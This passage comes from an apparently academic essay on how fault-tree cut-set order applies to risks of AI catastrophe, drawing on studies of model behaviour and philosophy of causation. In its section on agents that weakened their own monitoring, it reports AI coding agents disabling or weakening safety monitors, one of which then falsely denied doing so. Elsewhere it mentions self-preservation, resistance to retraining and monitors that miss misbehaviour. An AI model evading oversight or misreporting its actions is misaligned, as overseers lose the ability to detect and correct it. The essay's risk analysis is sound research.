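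Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a similar mixture of common cause and exceptions without any bad training. They tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, and a single underlying factor explained 60.2% of the variation between models, compared with 7.8% for the next factor. Self-preservation was the only exception, with a weak negative link to the common factor. It also affects a particular part of the tree, because a system that tries to preserve itself may resist correction.

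These are correlations, and Petrova and Burden point out that they may arise because developers who train for one good behaviour also train for the rest. About half of the variation in the common factor is also associated with general capability. But such correlations still matter for a forecast about a future system whose developer is unknown. Suppose half of developers are careful and half are careless, and that an unintended goal, a testing failure and a correction failure each have probability 0.1 at a careful company and 0.5 at a careless one. If the three are independent within each company, the average probability that all occur is (0.001 + 0.125)/2 = 0.063. Multiplying the three average probabilities, which are all 0.3, gives 0.027, less than half as much.

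It is unclear how general these findings are. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and finds that stopping training early usually avoids it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. It also finds that larger models are more susceptible, whereas Domingues and colleagues see no clear relationship with size. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to the length of the training answers, so other quick recoveries, including the one Wang and colleagues report, should be treated with caution. Behaviours that change together in one model may not do so in another. Nearly all of these experiments also measure bad answers to test questions in models that could not have caused a catastrophe, and a more capable system might find deception easier or have better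 reasons for it.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and that one then falsely denied what it had done. The agents were working on coding tasks inside the company, and OpenAI did not class the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

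A fault tree might represent such a case with two events, "agent misbehaves" and "monitoring fails", under an AND gate. But here the agent misbehaved by weakening the monitoring, so both events had the same cause. If each event had probability 0.01, multiplying them as if they were independent would give 1 in 10,000. If instead one misbehaving agent in ten disables its monitor, and the monitor misses 1% of the other cases, the probability is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 11 in 10,000. Misbehaviour could also weaken some of the preprint's barriers against loss of control, such as monitoring.

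Disabling a monitor does little harm by itself, and OpenAI found out about both incidents. A disaster would also require a harmful action while the monitor was off. Whether that action counts as a separate event depends on why the agents behaved as they did, which OpenAI cannot yet explain. It has suggested "benign" over-persistence but has not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). If an agent merely read an instruction too broadly, a harmful action would probably need a further cause, and the cut set would still have order 2. A tendency to evade monitoring might also cause the harmful action, which would reduce the order to 1.

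A model that behaves better can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the agent that made the false denial, stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes it as harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If a new model misbehaves half as often but its monitors miss twice the share of its misbehaviour, the probability of undetected misbehaviour stays the same.

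## Whether cut-set order describes the world or the model

A change in order sometimes reflects a discovery and sometimes only a choice. If OpenAI found that one tendency had led its agents both to evade monitoring and to take harmful actions, a second-order cut set would turn out to be first-order, and the company would have learned something alarming. When the Dutch team in the reactor study added events with a probability of one to mark changes in the voting rule, the order also changed, but nobody learned anything about the reactor. There are three positions on what order means:

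- It is an artefact, because a modeller can redescribe any scenario to give it a different order.
- Some ways of dividing a scenario are better than others, because their events can occur, be observed and be prevented separately.
- Order is meaningful relative to a purpose, such as choosing where to add a safeguard.

### Redescribing the same possibilities

The coin trick supports the first position, but a modeller could rule out such splits by requiring basic events to be logically independent. The two statements about the coin fail this requirement because they cannot both be false. The philosopher David Miller published an argument in 1974 that suggests the requirement is too weak.

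Miller was writing about how close a false theory is to the truth. An obvious measure is the number of errors it makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of forecasts of whether the weather will be hot, rainy and windy, when in fact it is all three. Weather could also be called "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. A forecaster can describe the same eight kinds of weather with "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", but the error counts change.

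| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

In the new words, the best forecast becomes the worst. Logic gives no reason to prefer the old words, even though the new ones look contrived, since someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan". In *The Problem of Verisimilitude and Counting Partially Identical Properties*, Britton (2004) accepts that Miller's argument makes such rankings relative to language and proposes a solution.

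A count of failures can also depend on the choice of basic events. Let A be a failure of alignment, O a failure of oversight, and E the event that both fail or neither does. The catastrophe A·O can also be written as A·E. If neither alignment nor oversight has failed, the world is two events away from catastrophe when the basic events are A and O, but only one away when they are A and E, because E has already occurred. If only oversight has failed, the world is one event away using A and O and two away using A and E.

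The order is still 2 in that example, but a more elaborate redescription changes it. Roll a four-sided die, and let P be the event that exactly one of two things happens: alignment fails, or the die lands on 1. Define Q and R in the same way for 2 and 3. If alignment fails, at least two of P, Q and R occur. If it doesn't, at most one of them does. Therefore

A = P·Q + P·R + Q·R

A single event of order 1 has become three cut sets of order 2. P, Q and R are logically independent, since all eight combinations of them are possible, but they are not probabilistically independent. If A has probability 0.1 and the die is fair, P, Q and R each have probability 0.3, and a modeller who treated them as independent would calculate A's probability as 0.216 instead of 0.1.

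The encyclopedia describes two main replies to Miller. One is that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. Applied to fault trees, this would mean that modellers with different lists of events were never talking about the same danger, so their disagreements would be impossible to settle. The other is that words like "hot" refer to real features of the world and words like "Minnesotan" do not. This reply is more promising, but it requires a way to tell which features are real. The encyclopedia suggests that taking part in causal relations might be one sign.

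### Cut sets and causes

Philosophers of causation have used something very like a cut set for decades. Mackie (1965) discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down by itself, and a fire could have started in other ways. But the short circuit was enough together with other conditions, such as flammable material nearby, and those conditions were not enough without it. On Mackie's theory, as Strevens (2007) puts it in *Mackie Remixed*, a cause is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

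In a fault tree, the short circuit would belong to a minimal cut set of order 2 or more, and the tree would have other cut sets for the other ways a fire could start. The order depends on how many accompanying conditions the modeller lists. If the modeller takes the flammable material and all the other conditions as given, the short circuit alone is a first-order cut set.

Later theories make this dependence on the modeller explicit. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) describe a situation with a list of variables and equations for how each variable would respond if someone changed the others. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would depend on the first under some suitable contingency. After a traffic accident, an engineer may blame the road, a sociologist the pub nearby, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. A suitable choice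 of variables can support each explanation. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that the world does not determine a single correct list of variables.

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies this theory to fault trees. Its main example is a lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public (who watch an underwater camera online) and the lock's operator fail to raise the alert. The tree has the same form as T = M + A·O, so the AI events can replace the lock events.

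Suppose that a malicious actor has gained control of an AI system and caused a catastrophe. Alignment had also failed, but oversight was working. Under the original version of the definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, the failure of alignment was a cause of the catastrophe, provided that the model calculates T directly from M, A and O. This is because the definition allows the modeller to consider what would have happened if there had been no malicious actor and oversight had failed, and in that case alignment would have decided the outcome.

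Adding a variable L for "alignment and oversight both fail" gives T = M + L. In the actual case, L did not occur. The definition requires the catastrophe to persist in the imagined contingency even when intermediate variables such as L keep their actual values. Without M or L there is no catastrophe, so the failure of alignment is no longer a cause. The extra variable reverses the result even though both models have the same minimal cut sets, {M} and {A, O}. Under an updated version of the definition, the failure of alignment is not a cause in either model.

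Despite such reversals, Caltais and colleagues find that if the events in one minimal cut set occur and no other basic events do, each of them is a cause under all three versions of the definition. Under the third version, which considers only contingencies that match what actually happened, a set of events is therefore a minimal cut set exactly when the events are enough for the top event and each is a cause by itself if only those events occur. When only the events in a cut set of order 6 occur, the disaster has six causes, and the absence of any one would have prevented it. If M, A and O all occur, no single absence would have prevented the disaster, and the causes are the pairs {M, A} and {M, O}, which are the tree's minimal path sets.

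Order therefore counts something causal, but only among the events on the modeller's list. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) proves that as variables are added to a model, an event can switch endlessly between being a cause and not being one. The proof starts with two unrelated events that both occur. The modeller adds a variable that would make the second event depend on the first only if the variable took an abnormal value, and this turns the first event into a cause of the second. Adding another variable can make it stop being a cause, and the modeller can repeat these two steps without end. Each new model agrees with the previous one about all the old variables.

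Halpern also shows how to stop the alternation. Suppose that only contingencies at least as normal as the actual case count, and that it would be abnormal for a new variable to depart from its equation. Then a single event that is not a cause can never become one as the model grows. Halpern admits that this is a strong assumption, but defends it by arguing that people would probably have noticed a new factor already if it mattered in normal circumstances. This defense is reasonable for Halpern's example of a rock that breaks a bottle, but less reassuring for a catastrophe that nobody has ever observed.

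### Dividing events where people can intervene

The second position requires only reasons to prefer some lists of events to others, not a uniquely correct list. James Woodward, a philosopher who analyses causation in terms of interventions, took up the question of how to choose variables in 2016. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* credits Woodward with treating this choice as a scientific problem that goes beyond the philosophical one of which properties are natural. On this approach, a good list helps people find out what would happen if they changed something.

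Some variables are bad because changing them is ambiguous. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* names Woodward among those who require variables to avoid this kind of ambiguity, and gives the example of total cholesterol. Different kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, so the result of raising the total depends on which kind went up. Better data would not remove this ambiguity. "Prevent alignment failure" is ambiguous in the same way, because alignment failure includes both misread instructions and hidden goals, which would affect oversight differently.

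Other lists are bad because their events are logically related. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, Martha says "hello" loudly. Nobody could stop her from saying "hello" while still having her say it loudly, so the two should not be separate variables. On a strict reading, Carlsmith's Disempowerment and Power-Seeking premises are related in the same way.

The events P, Q and R are logically independent, but defining them doesn't help anyone prevent a catastrophe. Someone who wanted to stop these events could work on alignment or tamper with the die. Tampering would change which of the three occurred, but if alignment had failed, at least two would still occur. By contrast, splitting "alignment fails" into an unintended goal (g) and a failure to correct it in time (c) draws attention to the fact that developers who fail to prevent the goal may still be able to correct it.

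This test gives a reason to reject the die and the coin besides their looking contrived, but many lists of basic events still pass it. For example, a company can prevent an oversight failure as a whole by replacing its review system, or prevent individual reviewers from missing problems by training them better. A list can therefore include either the oversight failure or the individual reviewers' misses as basic events, and the two choices can give different cut-set orders.

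### Counting for a purpose

A model's purpose can narrow the choice further. In *Causes and Explanations*, which set out their definition, Halpern and Pearl accept that the choice of variables is subjective and depends partly on what the model is for. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* emphasises practical limits, such as which measurements and modelling techniques are available. Reactor engineers appeal to both purpose and practical limits when they choose a level of detail.

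If the model is meant to help decide where to add a safeguard, a natural rule is to have one basic event for each thing the decision-maker could block separately. Under this rule, the route g·c·O has order 3 for a developer who can change the training, correct the system and monitor it. It has order 2 for a regulator who can ban the release of badly aligned systems and require companies to monitor the rest. It has order 1 for a customer who can only monitor the finished system and takes its goals as a background condition.

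All three answers to the question "At how many points could I block this route?" are correct. They depend on who is asking, but they are not matters of opinion, because a measure either blocks the route or does not.

Order may matter little for other purposes. Someone choosing between safeguards also needs to know how much each costs and how often it fails, and three weak barriers can be worse than one strong one. An analyst who wants only the total probability does not need the order at all.

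### A test for a split

Together, the second and third positions suggest a test for whether an AND split describes more than the modeller's wording. The modeller first states whose interventions count, and then checks five conditions:

1. The parts are logically independent, so every combination of their occurring and not occurring is possible.
2. Each part can happen without the others in practice as well as in logic. No known cause always produces them together.
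3. Someone could prevent each part on its own, without relying on a change in the others.
4. There is evidence for each part, ideally including cases in which it occurred and the others did not.
5. The conclusion drawn from the split survives a further split that is also reasonable by the first four conditions.

The fifth condition concerns the conclusion because the number itself rarely survives. Any further AND split that passes will raise it.

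The purely verbal split of "alignment fails", into "the system pursues goals" and an "if" statement about those goals, fails the first condition.

A more serious candidate is the split into an unintended goal, a failure of testing and a failure of correction. It too fails the first condition if "testing misses the problem" presupposes that there is a problem. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a variable for whether Jones dies just before turning 80 presupposes that Jones was born. The modeller can repair the split by rewording the second part as "the tests would miss an unintended goal if there were one", and the third in the same way.

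The reworded parts meet the second condition reasonably well. Ordinary test questions have exposed unintended behaviour in many models, and a test can have blind spots even when the model is harmless. The third is harder to meet. Developers can add test questions without changing the model, but trying to correct the model can make a test less informative, as Anthropic's safety training did with chat-like tests. Experiments provide some evidence for the first two parts, but there is little for a failure to correct a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

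Whether the split meets the fifth condition depends on what the modeller concludes from it. Write G for an unintended goal, t for tests that would miss it and d for an inability to correct it, so that A = G·t·d has order 3. Now split G into h, a goal that leads the system to deceive its testers, and k, any other unintended goal. If h is enough to defeat the tests, then t = h + t₂, where t₂ covers blind spots with other causes, and

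A = (h + k)·(h + t₂)·d = h·d + k·t₂·d

One cut set now has order 2, so the model no longer supports the claim that three separate things must go wrong. It still supports the claim that preventing unintended goals would prevent this kind of alignment failure, because every cut set still contains h or k.

The claim that "many things must go wrong" is justified only if separate actions could block the route to catastrophe at several points and no common cause is likely to defeat all of those actions. Carlsmith's six premises do not meet these conditions as they stand, partly because Alignment Difficulty is not an event. A shorter list might meet them, which would support the conclusion that there are several places to intervene. It would not support the conclusion that catastrophe is unlikely, because every event on the list might be probable.

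"One failure is enough" is trivially true if the modeller may merge any events. To be informative, it must mean that no AND split of the failure passes the test, given some stated background. The event M, "a malicious actor gains control of the system", does not qualify, because it splits into an attempt to take control and a failure of security, and this split passes the test. Attempts often fail, security flaws often go unexploited, and people can deter attackers or fix flaws separately. A rush to release that defeats both alignment and oversight is a better example of a single failure for a company's safety staff, who may be unable to slow it down. For a regulator with the power to delay the release, the same route has order 2, because it also requires the regulator to fail to act.

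### Which interventions count

The most serious objection to this test is that its third condition reintroduces the modeller's choice. Whether someone can prevent an event "on its own" depends on which interventions the modeller considers and what they count as a single one. In the die example, someone could prevent P and leave Q and R unchanged by adjusting the die or, in some cases, both alignment and the die. A modeller who counted this as one intervention would find P separately preventable. To that modeller, an ordinary improvement in alignment would look like three coordinated changes, to P, Q and R.

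Philosophers have raised the same difficulty for theories of causation based on interventions. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends an earlier proof that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe one causal system equally well. It then examines how far the possibility of intervening helps in choosing between them. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall 2016) considers several ways such theories might select the right level of explanation, and objects that they can recommend a level so high that the explanation is almost empty. A fault tree would do the equivalent if it explained a catastrophe by the single event "misaligned takeover".

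The best reply is that order is relative to a set of interventions but not therefore arbitrary. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of intervening on them. Similarly, once a modeller has listed the available safeguards, other people can check whether each one works without the others. Two modellers with different lists can compare them to see why their counts differ.

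The two ways of describing the die example also differ in practice. Better training can make alignment more likely whatever the die shows, so the people doing it don't need to know the result of the roll. To be sure of preventing P and nothing else, they would have to know in advance how both alignment and the die would turn out, and then choose what to change. The algebra doesn't reflect this difference, but it is a fact about how people can act, and they can discover it by trying.

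This reply is strongest where people have already tried the interventions. Developers monitor and retrain current models, and have seen each measure work or fail separately. It is a forecast that the two would still work separately on a system capable of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents have already weakened their own monitoring, and a more capable system might also resist retraining. A modeller who expects one tendency to defeat both safeguards will count one failure where another modeller counts two. The two modellers disagree about what AI systems will do, not about how to describe it.
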